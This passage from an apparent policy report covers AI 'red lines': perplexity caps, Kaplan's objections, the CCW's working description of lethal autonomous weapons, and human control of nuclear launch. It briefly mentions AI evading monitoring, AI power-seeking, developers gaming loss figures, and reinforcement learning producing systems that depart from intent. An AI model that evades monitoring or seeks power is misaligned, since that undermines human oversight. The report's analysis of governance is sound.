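Pachocki had made the case for this measure a week earlier. He argues mainly that surprising new abilities mostly appear as prediction improves. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. This is a strong reason for a general cap, because it could stop development short of dangers that nobody has imagined and that a list of forbidden abilities would therefore miss. Developers would agree not to pass a first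 limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

Perplexity also avoids one weakness of the computing thresholds that Khlaaf and her colleagues criticised, because a developer that learns to do more with less computation still gets a lower perplexity score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one of several tracking measures, and quotes a reaction that it is much better than computing power alone for this reason.

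OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, tested on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found from these scores that the models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate they would take about seven weeks, which leaves very little time to agree on a limit or build a new kind of monitor.

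Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss measures only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing well.

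Kaplan's examples, reported by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), compare OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's overall capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. The later GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, makes a similar comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal loss but scored 22 points apart, largely because of reinforcement learning.

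Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. At almost no expense, a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. The third is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

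Other critics have tried to measure the first problem or have found new ones. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that when perplexity stays constant, reasoning models with published weights improve about half as fast as the best such models do overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, so it would slow progress without setting the ceiling that Altman and Brockman describe.

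The scores are not directly comparable between companies either. David Manheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models split text into many more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Smaller pieces are easier to guess, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring per character would remove that distortion but would not settle which text to use. Outsiders can't easily check a test drawn from one company's private code, and a public test can end up in the training data.

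None of this rules out a general limit, since Pachocki himself wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan proposes also measuring a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far it speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but each is harder to measure. More basically, OpenAI's proposal does not give a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rule, as Constantin points out. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if the conditions for moving a limit turn out to be demanding, but nobody has written those conditions down yet.

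A general cap would do little to prevent the harms that the four hybrid proposals target. Impersonation requires only a fluent model, and many already exist. A small system can steer a drone towards a person, and a government could give launch authority to a program from the 1980s. Greater general ability is central to the worry only for mass manipulation, and current models are already strong at that. The cap is a response to the risk of losing control of far more powerful AI, so governments would still need separate rules for these four harms.

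### Lines without a threshold

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, expects a red line to mark an identifiable threshold after which governments take drastic action, and he cannot find one in the *Global Call*'s examples. AI already impersonates people on a large scale, so it is unclear what crossing a red line on impersonation would mean. The same objection applies to most of these proposals. For comparison, Habryka invented his own red lines, including bans on AI that threatens the jobs of any substantial part of the population or that takes water from communities short of it. He thought these were terrible policies, but could not see how they differed in form from the campaign's red lines. He also feared that people had signed the call with very different rules in mind.

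Segerie answers that the wording must come from negotiation. He adds that the campaign's core team could not agree on the wording either, that he thought some versions would do more harm than good, and that putting a specific line in the call would probably have ended the project. He doesn't mind if thresholds are arbitrary, as long as regulators choose a number. He cites a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year for a nuclear plant and remarks that regulators could have added or removed a zero. A treaty could state the principle and leave a technical body to set the figures and revise them as the science improves.

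Precise lines are possible. Segerie points to one in OpenAI's safety framework. The company would halt development if AI began to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and kept this up for several months. The halt would last until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. But this line can be precise because progress over time is measurable, and the example doesn't show that negotiators could find a similar number for manipulation.

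Habryka's definition of a red line also suits capability limits better than use bans. A capability limit needs a threshold because abilities grow by degrees. A use ban doesn't need one, and it can be valid even if people already break it, as laws against theft are. Habryka sees no natural threshold for self-replication, for example, since models gradually get better at the relevant tests. The OECD.AI post describes it as one of the easier lines to define, because copying involves identifiable actions. Both are right, since Habryka is describing the ability to self-replicate and the post is describing the act of doing so.

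For harder cases, the OECD.AI post proposes drawing one boundary around behaviour that is definitely acceptable and another around behaviour that is definitely not, then working through cases to narrow the grey area between them. Its example is a ban on AI "power-seeking". Answering a question persuasively presumably shouldn't count as power-seeking, and asking for more computing power to finish a harmless task might not either. The post arrives at something like a ban on any action that leaves the system much better able to pursue its goals later. This is more specific than a ban on "power-seeking", but it still seems to cover downloading a useful manual.

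Manheim doubts that wording is the main problem. He supports red lines only if they are backed by enforcement, and compares the current habit of drawing new ones to a town that keeps moving its "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down as the reservoir empties. Segerie accepts that enforcement is essential and would like an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the right to examine AI companies. Its inspectors could read a developer's safety case and repeat its tests, but would find it much harder to inspect an armed force that had built its own system in secret.

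## Autonomous weapons: a definition by capability, prohibitions on use

Negotiating the wording of a red line, as Segerie recommends, can take many years. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report containing an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), some prohibitions and measures to keep people in control.

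Autonomous weapons are hard to define because armed forces already own many weapons that perform some functions without human control. An anti-tank missile may steer itself after launch, and a warship's automatic gun may shoot down an incoming missile faster than any sailor could react. States that own such weapons will probably reject a definition that covers them. But a definition narrow enough to exclude them may also exclude a drone that spends a day over a town searching for a person to kill.

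The experts call their description in paragraph 25 of the report a working characterization rather than a definition. Pakistan's delegate explained that it "does not by itself prohibit anything, permit anything or impose any obligation", according to the transcript of the morning session on 31 August (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). It only determines which weapons the rest of the text covers. Delegates still spent most of that day arguing over it, because no later rule would apply to a weapon outside paragraph 25.

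### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

The adopted wording, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari examines in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), starts with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". A drone, a camera on a hill and a computer in a truck could therefore make up a single LAWS. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had used "functionally integrated combination" instead. Russia wanted the wording to cover systems whose parts sit in separate units, while Israel feared that "functionally" would bring in outside information sources that aren't part of the weapon. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, offered the adopted phrase as a simpler way of saying the same thing.

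The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". Norway called requiring all three a big concession, because it had wanted identification to remain only one of several alternatives. South Africa proposed adding "positively" before "identify" so that the text would require some certainty about the target. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway agreed that weapons ought to meet that standard but pointed out that the change would exclude any weapon that could not from the definition. The least accurate systems would then have escaped the rules. Skill thresholds in other capability limits have the same flaw.

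The system must also be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The United States, India, Israel and South Korea had asked for the words "with lethal force", and Russia argued that the group's mandate covered only lethal weapons. Opponents replied that the law of war also protects people from injury. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Panama's delegate asked whether the text would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb but not their life. Norway had objected that, under some of the proposed wording, a weapon could not be classified until it had been fired and the deaths counted.

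Under sub-paragraph (b), the other half of that compromise, a system remains a LAWS even if someone can also use it without killing anybody, for instance to destroy an empty vehicle. The Chair told delegates to read the opening and sub-paragraph (b) as one package. Together, they require a weapon to be able to kill, but it doesn't have to kill in any particular attack.

The opening ends with "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Switching the system on apparently doesn't count as intervention. Italy and France both described a LAWS as a system that, once someone activates it, can find and attack targets without further human action.

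Sub-paragraph (a) deals with decisions people make beforehand. A system is still a LAWS if a programmer gives it a set of potential targets or the characteristics of a target. It falls outside the description only if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Pakistan pointed out a problem with that last phrase, which was that armed forces usually define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" counted as a specific group, the exclusion would cover the weapons that worried people most, those that receive a broad profile and select their own targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, suggested "group of specific targets", and several states agreed. The Chair kept his word order because he thought the alternative made "group"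 superfluous.

But on 4 September, shortly before the group adopted the report, he stated an interpretation for the record that gave Pakistan and the ICRC most of what they wanted. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category or class and the system decides which objects to attack, it remains a LAWS. This reading is sensible, but a government can later dispute a spoken understanding more easily than words in the text.

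Brazil had a different worry about the exclusion. An operator could assign a specific target to a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until it attacks, and leave it searching for hours or days while the situation on the ground changed. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also chose the time and circumstances of the engagement. The Chair tried a shorter version, "the moment of engagement". The United Kingdom, which preferred "circumstances", objected that nobody fixes the precise moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided munition strikes, and Singapore made the same point about missiles and torpedoes. Requiring people to choose the moment would have removed many ordinary weapons from the exclusion and made them LAWS. The Chair's recorded explanation on 4 September covered who chooses the targets but not when the attack happens.

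Finally, sub-paragraph (c) allows states to revise the description later and to add or remove types of weapon. Norway, which thought the text was already too narrow, found this somewhat reassuring but warned that narrowing a broad description would be easier than widening a narrow one.

### Capability or purpose

The most important phrase in paragraph 25 is "capable of". India and Israel wanted to describe LAWS instead by what they were designed to do. According to the United Nations transcript of the morning session, Israel argued that legal definitions of weapons normally refer to design because it shows their intended use, and that other CCW protocols already do so. India said the point was not a red line. It distinguished "designed to" from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that had led to disputes.

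China proposed that the definition cover only a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations transcript. China's delegate gave the example of an autonomous device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield. In extreme circumstances, such a device might hit and kill someone, and a pure capability test could then classify it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

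The Chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers discovered was also extremely effective against tanks. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway also objected that intent is hard to prove, and that engineers build most weapons to produce a physical effect, such as an explosion, rather than specifically to kill people. A test of design intent would therefore limit the category to anti-personnel weapons.

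Even a small change to the capability wording drew objections. On the afternoon of 31 August, the Chair displayed a revised text without the word "can", in which components "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target. Russia, the United Kingdom and Ireland asked to restore "can". Ireland's delegate feared that the new phrase would suggest the designers' intent rather than what the system might do. The adopted text refers to capability again, using the phrase "capable of".

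The Chair closed the question on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he recorded that "is capable of" governs everything that follows it, including the manner of engagement. The description depends, in his words, on "what a system is capable of doing", not on its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and primary function and had not adopted them.

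Defining autonomous weapons by capability rather than purpose was probably the right choice. A purpose test can work for a nudification app because the seller advertises what it is for, but a weapon's design brief is usually secret, and the government that wrote it would be the main source of evidence about what it intended. China's example is still somewhat persuasive, since almost anything heavy that moves by itself could kill someone. But the definition requires a system to identify, select and engage a target, which excludes a flare that drifts onto a soldier because the flare doesn't select him.

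### One drone under three definitions

Suppose a factory makes a loitering munition with two modes. In the ordinary mode, an operator watches the video and picks the target. A software setting switches the munition to autonomous mode, in which it searches for vehicles of a certain shape and dives at one without human approval.

Under a pure capability definition, the drone is an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it, even if its owner never intends to change the setting. The exclusion in paragraph 25 adds an exception that depends on use. If the operator picks out one particular truck, the drone falls outside the description because a person has determined the specific target. The same drone, unaltered, falls within the description if the operator sends it after any truck in the valley.

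Software creates another difficulty, because the manufacturer might sell the drone without the autonomous mode and offer that mode later as a download. If the drone counts as capable before anyone installs the download, so might almost any armed drone with a camera and a good enough processor. If it doesn't count, a government could buy thousands of drones that fall outside the description and keep the software on a server until a war begins. Neither paragraph 25 nor the Chair's explanation resolves this.

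A definition based on purpose would depend on how the manufacturer documents the weapon. The designers might describe the drone as an operator-guided weapon, with an autonomous mode as a backup for when an enemy jams the radio link. Under China's wording, they could add that they built it to destroy vehicles, though this would not make the people inside any safer.

A definition based on use would apply when a soldier launched the drone in autonomous mode without enough human control, regardless of how the drone was shipped or documented. This definition describes the danger most accurately and doesn't restrict the ordinary mode. Its weakness is that the soldier can change the setting in seconds, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mode the drone was in.

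The table compares this drone with two weapons that many governments consider acceptable. A fire-and-forget missile, in its simplest form, locks onto a target that a person has chosen and then guides itself. A close-in defence gun is a ship's last resort against approaching missiles. In automatic mode, it tracks incoming objects by radar and fires at those that meet its criteria.

| Weapon | Capability, with the exclusion in paragraph 25 | Purpose, in China's wording | Use without enough human control |
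|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an autonomous setting | Covered, unless people choose the specific target | Not covered if the makers built it mainly to destroy vehicles | Covered only when someone launches it that way |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Not covered, because a person chose the target | Not covered if the makers built it mainly to destroy vehicles | Normally not covered |
| Ship's close-in defence gun | Probably covered in automatic mode | Not covered, because its job is to stop missiles | Normally not covered |

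The missile is the easier comparison. As Brazil pointed out, it also flies for a short time, so the operator's judgement about the target is still recent when it hits. Missiles that search for a target after launch are more like the drone.

The gun is a harder case because its crew sets criteria but doesn't choose each missile, so the exclusion doesn't clearly apply. The gun could also kill the crew of an aircraft that it misclassified as a missile. Czechia asked the group to avoid wording that would automatically cover air defences and similar systems, which have to react within seconds. Norway's delegate had already addressed this kind of concern in the morning session, saying that covering close-in guns would do no harm because they raise no particular problem of human judgement and control, according to the United Nations transcript. Whether covering them would do harm depends on the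 rules that apply to a weapon once paragraph 25 covers it.

### What the report prohibits

Brazil, speaking for about 40 states, described the report's approach as two-tiered, with a prohibition on some types of system and regulation of the design and use of others. A ban on producing everything that fits paragraph 25 would have required navies to give up their close-in guns.

The prohibitions are in paragraphs 31 to 34. Nigeria's delegate, summarising the draft at the start of the final week, said it prohibited systems that are inherently indiscriminate, systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and systems that nobody could otherwise use in compliance with the law of war. Each item names a kind of weapon, but a reviewer has to ask whether a commander could ever use the system lawfully. The loitering munition would probably pass, because a commander could send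 it against tanks in an empty desert. Sending it against vehicles in a crowded town might be unlawful, but that would not by itself make the drone a prohibited weapon.

These prohibitions add little to existing law. Türkiye said on 4 September that it read "must" in paragraphs 31, 32, 34 and several others as reflecting states' existing obligations, and as binding each state only to the extent of its own obligations. The Chair had told delegates earlier that week that they were not drafting a legally binding instrument. A government that believes existing law is sufficient (a position discussed under the case for banning conduct) could therefore accept the text without changing its view.

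The human-control measures in paragraph 36 are more practical, and they apply more to commanders and operators than to designers. The drafts called for a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation, human authorisation before any substantial change to the mission, and a way to deactivate the system in time. A commander might, for example, permit the drone's autonomous mode for 20 minutes, over one stretch of road, against armoured vehicles only. The crew of a close-in gun at sea could meet the same requirements fairly easily, which supports Norway's view that a broad description does little harm.

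Some measures apply before a weapon is used. Paragraph 37 concerns legal reviews, in which a state checks whether it could lawfully use a weapon, and the drafts also dealt with testing, reliability and explainability. But the text is a hybrid in this report's terms, because it mostly defines the weapons it covers by capability and mostly restricts how they are used.

The combination works reasonably well as long as nobody treats paragraph 25 as a list of forbidden weapons. Czechia's concern would become much more serious if later negotiators turned the description into a ban on possession. The opposite risk is that the prohibitions forbid so little that a wide description achieves nothing. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review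 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Austria's view that the outcome was well below its expectations.

### How much control is meaningful

Campaigners and many governments would judge the use of these weapons by whether they stay under meaningful human control, but they disagree about what that requires. A person might control a weapon by approving each strike, by setting tight limits in advance, or merely by being able to switch it off. Approval does little if the person has only two seconds to decide, and an off switch doesn't help if nobody notices that something has gone wrong.

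In the United Nations transcript, Cuba asked for an explicit requirement of meaningful human control throughout a system's life, from design to attack. Its delegate argued that choosing a target during planning doesn't guarantee control later, when the surroundings may have changed. Bangladesh said control should extend to choosing specific targets, not just naming a category. The research organisation INHR was concerned that a commander may be able to stop a highly capable system but still fail to notice that it is pursuing the mission in a way nobody intended.

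The report refers instead to "control and human judgment". The United Kingdom preferred this wording because people, not systems, exercise judgement and answer to the law. Türkiye insisted that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. It reads part of paragraph 36 as allowing a weapon to act by itself within limits that a person has already authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. Russia went further and said at the preparatory meeting that each state should decide the forms and methods of control. That would make the standard almost impossible to breach, since a government could define control as whatever its forces already do.

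Some people noticed that the word "meaningful" was missing. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a side event during the final week whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The adjective is vague, and negotiators could reasonably replace it with precise limits. The limits on time, area and targets are a start, but the drafts gave no figures for them.

### A ban on targeting people

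Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed a clearer line, under which states would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, prohibit those whose effects are too unpredictable, and restrict the rest. Either the design or the use would be enough for a breach. Building a loitering munition to recognise human figures would violate the prohibition, and so would using a version built to find trucks to hunt people instead.

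This closes the loophole in a pure purpose test, because it still covers a weapon that is put to a new use in the field, as the 88-millimetre gun was. It would also not cover the close-in gun. However, it would not protect the driver of a truck that the drone attacks as a vehicle, and a military could describe many attacks on people as attacks on the objects they carry or sit in.

China's proposal and the ICRC's both single out weapons meant for use against people. China made that condition part of its description of LAWS, which would have left all other autonomous weapons unregulated. The ICRC includes it in the prohibition instead, so other autonomous weapons remain subject to limits.

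Several participants in the final session wanted something similar. Sri Lanka asked for an unconditional ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons to prevent "digital dehumanization", the treatment of people as data for a machine to process. The Holy See also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose use can be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths. This is much stricter than the present law of war, which permits some such deaths. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots said that the experts' text did not address anti-personnel weapons and was a bare minimum.

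Such a ban rests on the view that a machine should not decide which person to kill, even if it would decide correctly. Governments that expect autonomous weapons to spare more civilians than frightened soldiers do will not easily accept this view. Russia claims that autonomous weapons have big humanitarian advantages.

### Sensors, networks and the school in Minab

Sari thinks the description may also be too broad in another way. The earlier phrase "functionally integrated" suggested that a component belonged to a weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The newer phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a possible target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and any of several weapons may attack it. The parts can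 change roles from hour to hour, so people can't always tell in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

The word "capable" adds to the problem. Sari argues in EJIL:Talk! that, read literally, it may cover sensors and computers simply because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality, and under this reading they might also have to review equipment that is not a weapon. India had a related concern about civilian research, because the same components have many peaceful uses.

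On a narrower reading, the whole combination must be capable of all three functions, so a sensor on its own is not a LAWS. Australia's delegate likewise said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the text was not meant to cover decision support systems that provide information to a LAWS. This resolves the problem of the weather station but not that of the shifting network, because legal reviewers still need to know which sensors, software and weapons to test together, and the answer may have changed by the time of the attack.

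Yet the same description can miss an AI system that has far more influence over who dies. The Minab school strike is a possible example, although much about it is disputed, including whether AI recommended the target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) put the number of children killed at about 120. It reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

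If AI recommended the school and an officer approved the recommendation, the strike would almost certainly fall outside paragraph 25. The officer would have determined the specific target, which is the condition for the exclusion. It wouldn't matter whether the officer had studied the evidence for an hour or clicked "approve" after five seconds. If AI played no part, the strike also falls outside, since none of these accounts describes a missile that selected the school by itself.

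This leaves a gap in the safeguards. The drafts included measures against automation bias, but these apply only to LAWS, which by definition can attack without an operator's intervention. The bias is likely to do most harm where a person has to approve each target. An armed force could avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by requiring an officer to approve each target, even if the officer has little time to review it.

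A separate rule on use would suit decision support better than widening paragraph 25, which would then cover everything from satellite maps to spreadsheets. That rule could be a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions, as Human Rights Watch proposes, or a milder minimum standard for checking each recommendation. Neither would require a definition of an autonomous weapon.

### The Review Conference

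The experts' report recommended that states at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 consider and endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The main question was whether they would start negotiating a treaty.

Support for negotiations had grown. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favoured moving to negotiations in September, 70 of them CCW members with a vote. Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than the coalition's headline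 suggests. Some of the apparent increase since September may therefore come from the looser measure.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law governs these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) critically describes how the text shrank. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. On Friday, it became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand.

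At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen still included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. According to JURIST, Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

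Thöni has a point, since the experts will be drafting an instrument rather than just elements of one. But the states that agreed in September on a definition of autonomous weapons have not committed to prohibiting any, and the consensus rule lets either Russia or the United States block whatever the experts produce. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. They could probably agree on a stronger text outside it, but Russia and the United States could decline to join.

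## Nuclear launch: what counts as leaving the decision to AI

Governments could not agree to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons, but they have been much more willing to say that people will decide on nuclear war. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, has promised in some form to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

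A ban on AI launch therefore looks like the simplest of the four proposals, but AI could supply all the reports a leader relies on to decide. A president might personally give the order after seeing only an AI system's warning, list of options and recommendation. The wording of the ban determines whether that president has left the decision to AI.

### From the sensor to the order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to watch over its nuclear weapons and to order or withhold their use. The details are secret and vary between countries, but in outline, a launch in response to an attack has six steps. Satellites and radars pick up signs of missiles, and officers assess whether the signs mean an attack. Planners supply options, mostly prepared long before the crisis, and advisers recommend one. The leader decides, and other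 officers then authenticate the order, transmit it and carry it out.

AI could enter at any of these steps. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that discussion has focused on warning, targeting and decision support. Some of this is already happening. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission. The commander mentioned analyzing vast data streams, which could be anything from maintenance records to missile-warning data.

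The table applies three common wordings to the six steps. The first two come from the *Global Call*'s item on nuclear launch. The third is a 2022 US commitment, which Stanford researcher Herb Lin quotes in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This "human in the loop" commitment requires a person to take part in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use.

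| Step | What AI might do | "Launch authority" | "Critical command-and-control decisions" | "Human in the loop", US wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Filter and combine signals | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if critical to informing the president |
| Warning assessment | Judge whether an attack is under way | Not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
| Options | Draw up responses and targets | Not covered | Arguably covered | Probably covered |
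| Recommendation | Rank the options | Not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
| Decision | Choose to launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Order | Issue, authenticate or carry out the order | Covered if AI can start the process itself | Covered | Covered |

"Launch authority" is the clearest wording and the narrowest. A leader who connects software to the missiles and walks away has clearly given up authority, but the phrase does not cover anything that happens before the decision. "Critical command-and-control decisions" could also cover the warning assessment, since few judgements are more critical than that missiles are on their way. A government could equally reply that an assessment only informs the leader's decision.

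The US wording is the broadest because it includes "informing". However, it requires only that a person take part in each critical action, and doesn't limit what AI does in that action. An officer who reads an AI assessment aloud to the president counts as "in the loop". Lin asks what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from screens driven by GPT. Lin also points out that the commitment does not ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon's standard for autonomous weapons.

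### What governments have promised

The best-known commitment is a single sentence from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes it from the White House account of the meeting. The commitment is a political statement, so neither country would break a treaty by abandoning it. It also covers only the decision, the fifth of the six steps.

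Other international texts are similar. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a paper on responsible nuclear practices to a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 2024 summit on military AI produced a Blueprint for Action with a point on "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions. The same three countries and Pakistan were among the states that endorsed it. Su and colleagues conclude that governments broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions humans must control.

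US legislation is slightly more specific. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Its examples of safeguards are the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes this as a direction that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. The passage it quotes is weaker, because it uses "should" rather than "must" and its examples mostly protect the last step, after the president has decided.

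Congress enacted the section, but under the heading "Sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. That heading usually marks an opinion, and such a statement of policy normally creates no duty that a court would enforce. The section also doesn't keep AI out of the earlier steps. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

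The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2023, would have had more force, but Congress did not pass it. It would have barred federal money for using an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. The bill was a use ban that relied on the budget for enforcement. Because it included target selection, it would also have covered a step slightly before the launch decision.

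The UN General Assembly adopted the widest wording on 1 December 2025, when it passed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that integrate AI, until states have eliminated the weapons. This wording covers every step because it applies to whole systems, but it leaves open what counts as oversight. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, even when they use the word "demands".

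RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained. So states that say humans will control the decision declined to support human control of the systems behind it. The wider wording probably lost the resolution some of their support. But the United States also voted against a much milder companion resolution on military AI, which mainly arranged informal talks and passed by 167 votes to 5. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation feared a step towards "a global governance regime". A government with that objection might have opposed a narrow resolution too.

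Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at the White House in September 2026. According to Lonergan, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control", which is far broader than the 2024 sentence but also much vaguer. In its own account, the US announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification and regards them as confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps that rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The incident channel could still be useful, because if an AI system in one country did something alarming, the other government could ask about it before reacting.

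The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow nuclear launch by AI but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls for such a commitment, ideally a binding agreement, and describes keeping a human in the loop as necessary but insufficient.

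### Perimeter and the meaning of "automatic"

The Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when it put into service a system called Perimeter, known to many in the West as the Dead Hand. The system was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership.

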